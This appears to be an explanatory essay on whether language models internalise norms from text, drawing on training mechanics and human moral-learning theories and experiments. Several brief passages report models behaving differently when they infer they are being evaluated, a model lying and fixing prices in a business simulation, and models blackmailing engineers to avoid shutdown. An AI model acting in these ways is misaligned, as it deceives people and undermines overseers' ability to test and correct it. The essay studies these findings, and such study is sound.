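# Whether language models adopt the norms they read in other people's conversations

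## How language models are trained, and what would make a norm their own

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text. People wrote nearly all the text it learned from, including books, news reports, code, and arguments on web forums. This text contains norms, or standards for how people should act, as well as facts. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, want to know whether those norms come to govern what a model does or remain only things it knows about people.

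Suppose a model is trained on thousands of forum threads in which someone lies, about a used car's mileage or an illness, and the other members find out and rebuke the liar. A company then uses the model to answer questions. The model may have learned that people condemn lying, much as it learned that people in Japan drive on the left. It may also be able to act the part of an honest speaker when a conversation calls for one. Or it may hold to honesty itself, and refuse to lie even when a lie would be useful and nobody has asked it to be honest. In an ordinary chat about used cars, the model would give the same truthful answers in all three cases. Understanding why the cases might still differ requires knowing what training rewards.

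### The stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of one half costs 0.69; a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. An algorithm then nudges the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up, so that the actual token becomes a little likelier next time. Over a whole text the loss is

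L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and mₜ is a switch. At 1, the token is a target, something the model must learn to produce. At 0, the model reads the token as context and pays nothing for failing to foresee it. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open datasets for training chat models, gives the loss in essentially this form, with the switch on only for the chat model's side of the conversation.

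Developers apply variants of this procedure in stages. The open models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) are a convenient example because their developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the models learn to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and similar text. A model that has had no later conversational training is called a base model, and it can continue many kinds of text, including forum threads and recipes.

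Midtraining follows pretraining and uses a smaller, more selective body of text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Some developers use this stage to train on synthetic documents, which a model has written in the style of articles, reports or stories.

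Post-training comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations between a user and "the Assistant", the character whose turns a chat model learns to write. Preference training takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO) for this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring rule rates them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scoring rule may be a program that checks a sum, or another model that grades an essay.

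Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, or about one for every 130 tokens of pretraining. Most of the text about lying in such a model's training data comes from other people's conversations.

### Whose words are targets

Suppose a user in a text says, "I told my sister the car was fine. It isn't," and the Assistant answers, "Call her before she drives it." What the model has to learn from this exchange depends on the stage of training in which it appears.

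| Stage | The user's confession | The Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Target | Target |
| Midtraining | Target | Target |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually context only | Target |
| Preference training | Context only | Becomes likelier if it is the better of two replies |
| Reinforcement learning | Context only | Counts only if the model wrote it; the score decides whether it becomes likelier |

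In pretraining, a model learns to predict every speaker's words, so in the forum threads it is trained on the lie as much as on the rebuke. A model that predicted such threads perfectly would produce fluent lies for the liar and fluent rebukes for everyone else, and nothing in the loss favors becoming one speaker over another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the related point that predicting a forum discussion well requires simulating its participants, with their goals, dispositions and ways of writing. Pretraining therefore strongly encourages the base model to represent the norm accurately, but doesn't particularly encourage it to obey the norm.

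Midtraining generally computes the loss over all of the text, as pretraining does, even when the text looks like a chat. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put part of their training material into conversational format and computed the loss over all of it, including the prompts, to match pretraining.

Chat fine-tuning usually computes the loss on the assistant's words but not the user's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical manual, explains that the model's job is to answer users, and that training it to predict their questions wastes training signal and may lead it to memorise them. Developers can often make this choice with one setting. In Hugging Face's widely used training software, documented in *SFT Trainer*, a developer with a set of conversations switches on an assistant-only option. For data already split into prompts and completions,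 the software leaves the prompts out of the loss by default. The developers of the models documented in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also exclude the output of tools from the loss, so that the model uses the results without learning to write them.

Some models learn to produce both the prompts and the responses during fine-tuning. One example is the model in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The phrase "fine-tuned on conversations" is therefore not enough to establish whose words a model learned to produce.

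Here, "third-person text" means text in which someone other than the model speaks or acts, and the model's "own reply" means text it learns to produce in its own turn. Context-only text also affects what the model learns. For example, fine-tuning shapes how the model responds to a confession in its context, although it doesn't reward the model for being able to write one.

### Norms, watching and doing

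*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses "norm" to mean a group's rule about what its members may, must or must not do in a given situation. A norm differs from a fact about how they behave. "Half the sellers on this forum shave miles off the odometer" is a fact, and a model could learn it from the same threads where it learns that sellers ought not to. According to the encyclopedia, a norm that a person has adopted guides their own behaviour and serves as a standard for judging behaviour. A language model can easily learn to produce such judgments, since forums are full of them and it is trained to predict text. Evidence that it has adopted a norm therefore needs to show that the norm guides its own behaviour.

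Psychologists, following Albert Bandura, distinguish two ways a person might acquire a norm: observational learning, from what others do and what happens to them, and enactive learning, from one's own actions and their consequences. When a boy loses his pocket money for lying, he learns enactively, and a sibling who sees it happen learns by observation.

Pretraining corresponds only roughly to watching, and post-training only roughly to doing. In pretraining, the model also has to predict each speaker's next word and is corrected for every error. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the Assistant's replies, but someone else usually wrote them, so this is closer to reciting than to acting. Reinforcement learning fits the enactive description best, because the model produces the reply itself and a consequence follows.

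### Knowing, performing and holding

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished participants, who accept the rules of a practice, from observers, who do not. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hart's positivism* add that even observers must grasp that participants see the rules from the inside, or their observations will be inaccurate. So a person can understand a norm in detail and with sympathy without accepting it. A language model that explains well why lying damages trust may be in the observer's position.

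Performative conduct lies between the two. It follows a norm only while a role, a prompt or an observer calls for it. Marks and colleagues offer a comparison from childhood. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while the same child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act, though the visible behaviour can be nearly identical. Similarly, a model that speaks honestly under the instruction "you are an honest adviser" may only be playing a part, like a child cast as the honest friend.

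Holding is the outcome that psychologists since Herbert Kelman have called internalization, in which a norm taken from others comes to govern conduct without outside pressure. For a language model the working definition used from here on consists of five tests:

1. Does the norm reach situations absent from training?
2. Does it appear when the model speaks for itself, and not only in a role?
3. Does it hold when nothing suggests an observer?
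4. Does it survive later training on other things?
5. Does it hold when keeping it costs the model its assigned goal?

All five are tests of function. Saying that a model "holds" a norm describes a pattern in its conduct and leaves open whether models have experiences, a possibility that Marks and colleagues call plausible but highly uncertain. The answers also come in degrees. People sometimes break norms they hold, and a model that lies in two trials out of a hundred comes closer to holding a norm against lying than one that lies in sixty.

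*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for facts by measuring how deeply a model believes something false. In their main setup, the researchers trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a falsehood as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They then gave the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and checked which temperature it used. For comparison, they stated the falsehood in a model's instructions instead of training on it. With both methods, models used the false fact in new tasks. But when a second model argued against it over several turns, the instructed models often gave it up, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it.

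Passing the test of reach proves little by itself. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model could treat a norm just as inconsistently, which is why there are five tests instead of one.

For the forum reader, reach would mean something like refusing to falsify a laboratory record, a setting far from used cars. The test of speaking for itself applies only to the Assistant's own turns, when it hasn't been asked to play another part. A model that writes lies for a swindler in a story hasn't broken a norm, and it gets no credit for candour when asked to play a saint. Some theorists regard the Assistant as just another character. The test doesn't settle that dispute, because it only requires distinguishing the model's default behaviour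 from its behaviour in an assigned role.

The human counterpart of the unobserved case is an anonymous game played only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people routinely cooperate in such games, even when they know that they can't be identified and won't play again. With models, the difficulty is ensuring that they can't tell they are being observed. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its code only during evaluations. The model then did add them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints aren't a moral matter, but the result makes it hard to trust a model's good conduct in any test it could recognize.

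The experiment by Zhao and colleagues illustrates the evidence needed to show that a norm survives later training. They midtrained three base models on about 200 million tokens of documents and reasoning, covering both harmful requests and ordinary tasks. The share of attacks that drew harmful answers fell from 25–34 percent to 5–8 percent. Most of that gain remained after fine-tuning on general material alone, whereas models without the midtraining became less safe as the fine-tuning data included fewer safety examples. The change in behavior was durable but narrow, and it can't be attributed to reading alone because the midtraining included worked answers as well as documents.

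Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the midtraining of a small model, OLMo 2 1B, with extra documents inserted. A coin flip decided which of two matched documents went in. A single reading made a document's wording slightly more probable on average, and 89 percent of that effect remained after full post-training. A model can evidently retain traces of what it read through post-training. But a trace of wording is a kind of memory, which is different from adopting a norm, since a model might remember every rebuke on the forum and still lie.

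The hardest test for a model that is only performing a norm is probably whether it follows the norm when its assigned task conflicts with it. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues recount, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry, facing fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions as drastic as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. In both cases, the models probably knew the norms they broke. But a model that recognises a scenario as fictional may treat lying as a move in a game, so a failure is most informative when the scenario gives the model no reason to think the stakes are pretend.

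## Psychological theories of learning norms by watching and by doing

The debate over the difference between performing a norm and holding it predates language models, and psychologists have drawn the line in different places. Suppose a nine-year-old girl on a bus sees her aunt find a wallet full of cash and hand it to the driver. At the next stop the owner boards and thanks the aunt. A month later the girl finds a wallet in a park, with nobody in sight, and takes it to the police station. Whether she now holds the norm herself depends on why she did it and on what she would do in other circumstances.

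An act alone doesn't show why someone did it. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, give the example of someone who carries a traveller's suitcase off a train and may want to help, steal the suitcase or arrange a date. They add that children sometimes help only because adults have taught them to, much as they learn to eat with a fork.

### Learning from an example

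Earlier learning theorists, including B. F. Skinner, held that people learn to imitate by being rewarded for imitating. On that view, the girl on the bus learned nothing, because she did nothing there and received no reward. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, objected that people often watch something, do nothing at the time, and reproduce it weeks later. In his account, the observer forms a representation of the conduct, which guides action when an occasion arises. He expanded the theory in a 1977 book with the same title and again in 1986. His 1989 chapter, *Social Cognitive Theory*, summarizes the later version.

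In Bandura's account, observational learning has four steps, starting with attention. A girl watching her aunt hand over a wallet has to notice that the cash is still inside, not just what color the wallet is. The company people keep limits what they can notice, and they pay more attention to attractive or successful people.

The next step is retention, in which the girl has to store what she saw as an image or in words. Bandura thinks words account for much of the speed of human learning because they hold a lot of information in a compact form. Someone who memorizes a route as "right, left, right, right, left" remembers it better than someone who pictures the streets. The girl could likewise store what she saw as "Lost things go back to their owners."

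Reproduction turns the stored idea into action, which takes skill. A small child may know how to drive a car from watching others but be too short to work the controls. Returning a wallet requires less, perhaps only the nerve to talk to a police officer.

The last step is motivation. The girl needs a reason to act, and Bandura names three kinds: consequences she has experienced herself, consequences she has seen others experience, and her own approval or disapproval of what she does. If any of the four steps fails, the wallet could stay in her pocket, and an onlooker couldn't tell which step had failed.

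Because motivation comes last, a person can learn conduct completely and never show it, so Bandura separates acquisition from performance. A person who has watched someone else solve a maze can show what they learned by describing the turns, whereas an experimenter can test a rat only by running it through the maze. In Bandura's 1965 experiment with an inflatable doll, children who were offered a reward performed aggressive acts that they had learned from a film but had not shown before. "Performance" here means carrying out what one has learned, for whatever reason. It is broader than performative conduct, since it includes a girl returning the wallet out of deep conviction.

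The girl can also learn something more general than what she saw. In what Bandura calls abstract modeling, observers extract the rule behind several examples and apply it to new ones, as children do when they hear passive sentences about some things and then make up their own about others. A girl who has extracted the rule from what she saw on the bus can apply it to a lost phone. Bandura also held that the basic process is the same whether the example reaches the observer through live action, pictures or words, though words often carry less information and hold attention less well. A story about an honest aunt could therefore teach the girl some of what she would learn from watching the aunt.

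The owner's thanks also affect the girl. Bandura calls this vicarious reinforcement, a change in an observer's behavior that comes from seeing what happens to someone else. The term only describes the effect, and he offers several explanations for it. The girl learns from the thanks that people approve of returning wallets. She may also come to expect thanks herself, share some of her aunt's pleasure, or think more highly of her aunt. Seeing someone punished can have the opposite effect, but if the punishment looks unjust, it may turn observers against the punisher. If a man on the bus pockets a wallet and nobody objects, the girl may conclude that pocketing wallets is allowed. Bandura reports that seeing a transgression go unpunished seems to encourage observers about as much as seeing it rewarded.

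Observers often grasp a rule faster than people who learn from the consequences of their own acts (enactive learning), who must also choose what to do and cope with their own successes and failures. But direct reward keeps people going better than watching others be rewarded. Bandura remarks that no employer would try to maintain output by having most of the staff watch a few colleagues get paid.

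### What keeps the conduct going

Bandura argues that people come to judge their own conduct. If only outside rewards and punishments moved them, they would change their behaviour to suit whoever was near, and most people don't. A child builds her moral standards from what adults tell her, how they react to her conduct, and the standards they keep for themselves. She has to construct these standards because the material is inconsistent. For example, an aunt who returns a lost wallet may keep the extra change when a cashier miscounts. Adults who preach a strict standard and practise a loose one make a child less likely to adopt the strict one.

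Once a person has a standard, she expects to feel pride if she meets it and to reproach herself if she doesn't. Bandura calls these reactions self-sanctions, and in his theory they keep people's conduct consistent with their standards. He wrote in 2001 that people are "not only knowers and performers" but also react to themselves.

Herbert Kelman's theory, which he first published a test of in 1958, grew out of work on persuasion. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) explains that he began with two categories, public conformity and private acceptance. Religious converts and people who had undergone "brainwashing" fit neither, because their beliefs had changed but the new beliefs stayed separate from the rest of their values and needed constant support from other people. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes, each with its own condition for when the resulting conduct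 appears.

| Process | Why the girl returns the wallet | When she returns it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To win approval or avoid a scolding | When the person who would praise or scold her can find out |
| Identification | To be like her aunt, or to be what her aunt expects of a niece | When her tie to her aunt is on her mind |
| Internalization | Because it fits values she has, such as fairness | Whenever those values bear on the case |

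Someone who controls rewards tends to produce compliance, someone attractive tends to produce identification, and someone credible tends to produce internalization. In the 1958 experiment, Kelman played Black college freshmen a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's school segregation ruling, with a speaker introduced as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then gave their opinions under one of three conditions: the speaker was watching and on their minds, he was only on their minds, or he was neither. As Kelman had predicted, the powerful speaker influenced opinions only when he was watching and the attractive speaker only when students had him in mind, while the credible speaker's influence required neither. However, agreeing with a recording on a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so the experiment is better evidence of when each kind of influence appears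 than of how people behave under temptation.

The processes also end under different conditions. Conduct based on compliance stops when the rewards change, and conduct based on identification stops when the relationship is no longer satisfying. Internalized conduct stops when the person comes to think it no longer serves her values. Even before then, another value or the pressure of a situation can override it, so Kelman doesn't expect a girl who has internalized the norm to return every wallet.

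Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats internalization as a matter of degree. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), citing Kelman, define it as turning external regulation into internal regulation. A further process, integration, fits the new regulation into the self. The theory concerns extrinsic motivation, which is doing something for a result rather than for enjoyment. Ryan and Deci (2000) write in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that such motivation can reflect anything from outside control to true self-regulation.

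The scale has four main points. Under external regulation, the girl returns the wallet for a reward or to avoid punishment. Under introjection, she returns it because she would feel guilty or ashamed if she kept it, so the pressure now comes from within her. Under identification, she thinks returning lost property is important. Under integration, that conviction also fits with her other values and her idea of who she is. She may still dislike the walk to the police station, since even fully integrated behavior isn't done for enjoyment.

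"Identification" means something different in each theory. For Kelman, the girl identifies with her aunt, whereas for Deci and Ryan, she identifies with the value of the act.

Deci and Ryan (2008) care more about the kind of motivation than the amount, and criticise Bandura, among others, for focusing mainly on the amount. They contrast autonomous motivation, in which a person acts with a sense of choice, with controlled motivation, in which she feels pushed. A girl driven by guilt may be highly motivated to return a wallet, but her motivation is still controlled.

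### Accepting a rule, and expecting others to follow it

None of this explains why two children may treat the same rule so differently. Parenting researchers had long studied which methods of discipline, such as reasoning with a child or asserting power over her, led to more internalization. In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) proposed looking at whether the child perceives the parent's message accurately, and then whether she accepts or rejects it.

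If the girl had kept the wallet and her father had scolded her, she might have thought he was telling her to hide things better, or not to pick up dirty objects in parks. Those would be failures of perception. Or she might have understood him and rejected the lesson because he had kept a stranger's umbrella the week before. In Grusec and Goodnow's account, she is more likely to accept it if she thinks his reaction is appropriate, if she has some motive to take his side, and if the value seems to come from herself. They also allow for a child who moves beyond her parent's position, which would count as a failure if internalization were only copying.

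*Beyond Cognition* (1994), a commentary published alongside the theory, argued that the theory best suits middle childhood and adolescence, and that research on younger children should look at early emotional processes, including sensitivity to broken standards. *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* replied that the theory gives emotion as much weight as thought and also applies to preschoolers. Both papers agreed that a child needs more than comprehension.

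The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri focused on how a person's conduct depends on what she expects of others, a dependence that the other theories mostly treat as immaturity. In her account, someone follows a social norm when she knows the rule and prefers to obey it provided that she expects enough other people to obey it (an empirical expectation) and expects enough other people to think that she should (a normative expectation). In some cases, the people who think she should obey may also be prepared to punish her if she doesn't.

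The preference is conditional, so a norm can exist in a town where hardly anyone obeys it. People there know the rule and would follow it if they expected others to, but they don't expect that. If the girl moves to that town and starts keeping wallets, her expectations have changed, but her preferences may be the same. Bicchieri contrasts such norms with moral rules, which people follow regardless of what they expect others to do.

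### When the norm is one's own

The theories disagree most clearly about awkward cases, such as one in which the girl alone in the park badly wants the money and takes the wallet to the police only because she would despise herself for keeping it. Bandura would count the norm as hers, since he holds that personal standards govern conduct through self-reproach. Deci and Ryan would call this introjection, which is well short of integration. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) call an action self-determined to the extent that a person does it willingly and her sense of self endorses it, but the girl is in conflict with herself. Kelman's scheme has no obvious place for her. Nobody is watching, so this isn't compliance, but a standard that she obeys with resentment doesn't fit easily among her values either.

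Suppose instead that she returns the wallet because that is what her aunt would do. Kelman would call this identification, and a bitter quarrel with the aunt might end it. Bandura has no reason to discount the norm because it came from her aunt, since the standard is the girl's own if she now judges herself by it. Grusec and Goodnow add that accepting a value depends partly on its seeming to be one's own, so forgetting the afternoon on the bus might help make the value hers.

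If the girl soon starts keeping wallets in the town where everyone keeps the ones they find, Kelman would probably conclude that she never internalized the norm of returning them, since internalized conduct is supposed to be independent of its source. Bicchieri would see her as an ordinary follower of a social norm responding to new information. Both could be right, because they are answering different questions, but the difference matters to someone trying to tell from a change in conduct whether a norm has disappeared.

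Bandura's theory makes lapses even harder to interpret. In *Mechanisms of moral disengagement in the exercise of moral agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) reject the idea that internalization creates a conscience or superego that constantly monitors conduct. They argue that self-sanctions have to be activated and that people have many ways to avoid activating them, so the same standard can permit quite different conduct. If the wallet belonged to a landlord who had evicted the girl's best friend, she could keep it and tell herself that the money will help her friend, or that it's nothing next to what landlords take. She could also call it "finding" rather than stealing, hold an older cousin responsible for telling her to keep it, decide that the landlord won't notice the loss, or blame him for being careless.

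This seems realistic, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove. If the girl returns the wallet, she has the standard, but if she keeps it, she may still have the standard and have disengaged it. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of the standard, such as her returning wallets when no excuse is available. Her excuses are weaker evidence, because someone with no norm against keeping wallets has nothing to excuse to herself but may still want an excuse for her parents.

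Kelman's account is the easiest of these to turn into a test, because he defines each process partly by when the conduct appears. His surveillance condition is close to testing whether the conduct continues unobserved, and his salience condition resembles testing whether a norm appears outside a role. Deci and Ryan's distinction between a norm that a person endorses and one that she only feels internal pressure to follow is harder to test, because the girl who endorses the norm and the girl who feels pressured both hand in the wallet.

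### Watching and doing

According to Bandura, people can make a norm their own after only watching others follow it, and people who have lived by a norm may still only be acting it out.

People can adopt standards they have watched others follow. In experiments by Bandura and others, children who saw a model set a demanding standard for rewarding herself later held themselves to a similar one when they were alone and free to take the rewards. But people can also act on a norm without adopting it. Bandura writes that when outside pressure overcomes a person's own judgment, the result is "cheerless compliance." For example, a girl whose parents make her hand in every coin she finds may do so for ten years and stop when she leaves home.

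Kelman's doctoral research supports the same conclusion. The pupils he pushed hardest to endorse a position endorsed it most but changed their own minds least. Deci and Ryan would expect this result because pressure produces controlled motivation.

Bandura classed learning by doing as a special case of observational learning. People who act and see what follows are observing themselves, and they form an idea of what works in much the same way as they would from watching someone else. The girl at the police station watches the officer's face just as she watched the owner's face on the bus.

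Doing still lets a person practice skills that watching doesn't test, and it brings direct rewards, which sustain effort better than seeing others rewarded. Other people also approve or disapprove of what she does, and she builds her standards partly from their reactions. But how she learns a norm is separate from why she keeps following it. She may learn it by watching or by doing, and in either case she may hold it as her own or merely obey it.

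### What the learner has to have

All of these theories are about human beings, and parts of each depend on the fact that people have bodies and that most were brought up by someone and dislike punishment.

In these theories, the body matters both for reproducing observed behaviour and for feeling. Bandura's examples of reproduction are largely about coordinating limbs, and golf and swimming are the hard cases because people can't see their own movements. Bandura's *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007) treats the sensory, motor and cerebral systems as tools that people use for their own ends. Feeling is harder to set aside. Pride and self-reproach are emotions, and Bandura's *Selective moral disengagement* (2002) makes emotional self-regulation the link between moral reasoning and moral action. Jensen and colleagues likewise argue that recognising someone's need doesn't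 by itself lead to helping, and that a felt response has to motivate it. They also observe that very simple computer programs can appear prosocial, so helpful conduct is poor evidence of feeling.

Grusec and Goodnow's account is about how a child responds to a parent, so it requires a caregiver or someone like one. Kelman's identification requires a relationship that the person wants to keep. Deci and Ryan's three basic needs are autonomy, competence and relatedness (the need for connection with others).

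Compliance and external regulation need a learner with something to gain or lose, and so does vicarious punishment, though less obviously. According to Bandura, what happens to other people influences an observer because she judges that the same is likely to happen to her. A nine-year-old girl who believed that nobody ever scolds children her age would learn from a thief's arrest that people disapprove of theft, but she might not fear being punished herself.

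Much of these theories still applies to any learner, whatever it is made of. Researchers can test which features of an example the learner picked up, whether it retained them, and whether it extracted a rule that applies to new cases. They can also compare what it is able to do with what it does, which is Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance, leaving out physical movement. Grusec and Goodnow's two steps become stating a rule correctly and acting on it. Testing Kelman's conditions requires only a way to vary who is watching and which relationship is salient. Integration applies in part, since researchers can check whether a norm agrees with the learner's other commitments, but they can't infer the sense of willingness that Deci and Ryan describe from conduct alone.

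Moral disengagement and conditional preferences each suggest an experiment. A researcher can test for disengagement by giving the learner an excuse to keep a lost wallet, such as a rich and unpleasant owner, and seeing whether the learner uses it. She can test for conditional preferences by saying that nobody locally returns wallets but everybody thinks people should, then that everybody returns them but nobody thinks people should, and seeing in which case the learner keeps the money.

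## Experiments with people who watched, overheard or acted

An experimenter can't see why a girl returns a wallet, but can change what she has watched, who is in the room and how much she gives up by returning it. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1960s, usually with children and small prizes. The results mainly help show whether people apply a norm in new situations and whether they follow it when nobody is watching. There is less evidence that they keep following it over time.

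### Learning more than one shows

In Bandura's 1965 experiment with the inflatable doll, 66 nursery-school children watched a film with one of three endings. In one, a second adult praised the doll's attacker as a "strong champion" and gave them candy and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called the attacker a bully and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine, according to *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*, a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University. The remaining children saw an ending with no reward or punishment.

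The children then had a chance to play with a doll themselves. Those who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer of the attacks than the others. But when an adult offered every child stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, the difference disappeared, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from UTEP. Seeing the punishment had made the children less likely to copy the attacks without reducing what they had learned.

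It's less clear what the children learned about right and wrong. A child who saw the spanking might have concluded that hitting is wrong, or only that one adult dislikes it. The offer of juice doesn't settle this, because an adult who asks to see the blows is also permitting them. An inflatable doll is also a toy made for hitting. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether any child held a norm. On the test of reach, *Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children*, a 2022 critique, notes that children in this line of research also invented aggressive acts and carried aggression into new settings.

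Watching can strengthen a prohibition too. *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability* describes an experiment with ninety boys from preschool and the second and third grades. Some of them watched, on television, another child resist attractive toys that an adult had forbidden. When left alone with forbidden toys, these boys broke the rule less than boys who had seen no such film, and the difference remained a week later. This is evidence on three tests, because the boys saw no observer, faced a temptation and had a week to forget. But an adult in the same setting gave the rule both times, so the film may have helped the boys keep a rule they had already accepted and not taught them a new one.

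### From what people do to what they should do

A child can copy an act without having any view about how other people should behave. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello tested whether three-year-olds form such a view in a 2011 experiment. The children watched an adult use unfamiliar objects in a particular way, as though this were routine. The adult didn't teach them or use words such as "should." A puppet then used the objects differently, and children objected. In a simpler 2016 experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, children saw an adult perform a single spontaneous and rather pointless action, and they still protested when a puppet did something else.

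These children had gone from "she did it that way" to "that's how one does it" on very little evidence. Their protests show that they were applying a standard to others. Adopting a norm also means following it oneself, even when that means giving something up, and this may take more evidence. Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, describe experiments in which children aged four to eight shared more after watching two or three people share, but not after watching one person share several times. Sharing requires a child to give something up, whereas correcting a puppet doesn't.

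*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) compared how children are influenced by what a group does and by how it reacts to someone who acts differently. In the experiment, 44 three-year-olds watched videos of adults getting a toy out of a box. In most versions, four adults used a slow, roundabout method and a fifth used a quicker one, and the four then reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference. Another version evened out how often the children saw each method. Children preferred the group's method regardless of how the group reacted. This suggests that three-year-olds give a great deal of weight to what most people do, even when those people clearly approve of something else. However, with only eleven children in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect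 of the reactions, and the task did not involve a moral norm.

Disapproval does affect even younger children. Turner and colleagues recount an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds saw one adult do something with a toy, such as pull it apart, and another adult respond angrily or neutrally. The toddlers copied the action less after seeing the anger, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. They had learned from a reaction aimed at somebody else, as a forum reader does, but they had not adopted a norm that they followed when that adult couldn't see them.

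Schroeder and colleagues' own experiment is the most informative of the watching experiments, because they measured beliefs, moral judgments and behavior separately. They showed 99 children from the Boston area, aged nine to eleven, a slideshow about "Neighborhood X." Half the children saw residents behave well in eleven scenes, and the other half saw the same actors behave badly. In one scene, a woman drops some money, and another woman either hands it back or pockets it.

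The children then estimated how many residents would do each of five things. The slides had given no information about three of them: recycling, carrying groceries for an elderly neighbor, and keeping a package meant for another household. Next, each child divided thirteen quarters between themselves and an unnamed child from Neighborhood X. Children who kept more quarters got a better choice of prizes.

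Children who had seen the bad neighborhood expected worse behavior there, including behavior the slides hadn't shown. They typically gave five quarters, while those who had seen the good neighborhood typically gave six, and their odds of giving less were about 3.4 times as high. No slide had shown anyone dividing money, so the children had learned something more general than the specific acts they saw.

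However, the children's own moral judgments of the five acts were much the same before and after the slides. At the end, the researchers invited the children to help them by turning words into code. The slideshow a child had seen didn't predict how many words they coded, but their opinion of people in their own neighborhood did.

The norms of Neighborhood X passed the test of reach and influenced an anonymous choice with something at stake, but they did not affect how the children behaved outside the neighborhood. Bicchieri's theory predicts this kind of pattern, since someone with a conditional preference behaves differently where she expects others to behave differently. A researcher who had counted only the quarters might have concluded that the slideshow had made the children meaner in general.

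The difference of one quarter also has other possible explanations. Schroeder and colleagues couldn't rule out that children wanted to punish a badly behaved neighborhood, or saw its residents as outsiders. The unpleasant slides made children sadder, and sadder children gave less, although their beliefs about the neighborhood still predicted their giving after the researchers controlled for mood. Nearly all the children also approved of good conduct so strongly at the start that the questions could hardly have measured an increase in approval.

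When dividing quarters with a child from their own neighborhood, 72 of the 99 gave at least six, so here too a good example had little room to increase giving, and did not do so. Good examples may also influence children less than bad ones do. Schroeder and colleagues cite research by Westhoff and colleagues in which children, teenagers and adults all became less generous in ungenerous surroundings, but only the teenagers and adults readily became more generous in generous ones.

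### When words and deeds disagree

Language models learn both from what people say about conduct and from accounts of what people did, and the two often conflict. Psychologists have created the same conflict in experiments where adults recommend one standard and follow another. In *Preaching and Practicing*, Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes (1967) varied whether an adult taught children a strict or lenient standard for rewarding themselves, and whether the adult followed a strict or lenient one.

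Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. Self-indulgent adults had the worst influence, and their pupils tended to break both strict and lenient rules. The adults' hypocrisy thus seems to have made children less likely to follow other rules as well as the one the adult taught but broke. Even so, Rosenhan and colleagues concluded that what the adult taught influenced the children more than what the adult did.

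Experiments on generosity suggested the opposite. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek (1970) had children watch someone who either gave away some winnings or kept them, and who argued for either charity or greed. How much the children gave depended mainly on what the person had done. In a 1975 experiment with 140 children aged seven to eleven, described in Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity*, J. Philippe Rushton also compared the effects of example and preaching. When he tested the children again two months later, those who had watched a generous person were still giving more.

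Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. An adult who teaches a child when to take a reward is setting the rules of a game, and children expect games to have rules. A speech in praise of charity sets no such rule, so a child can agree with it and still keep the money.

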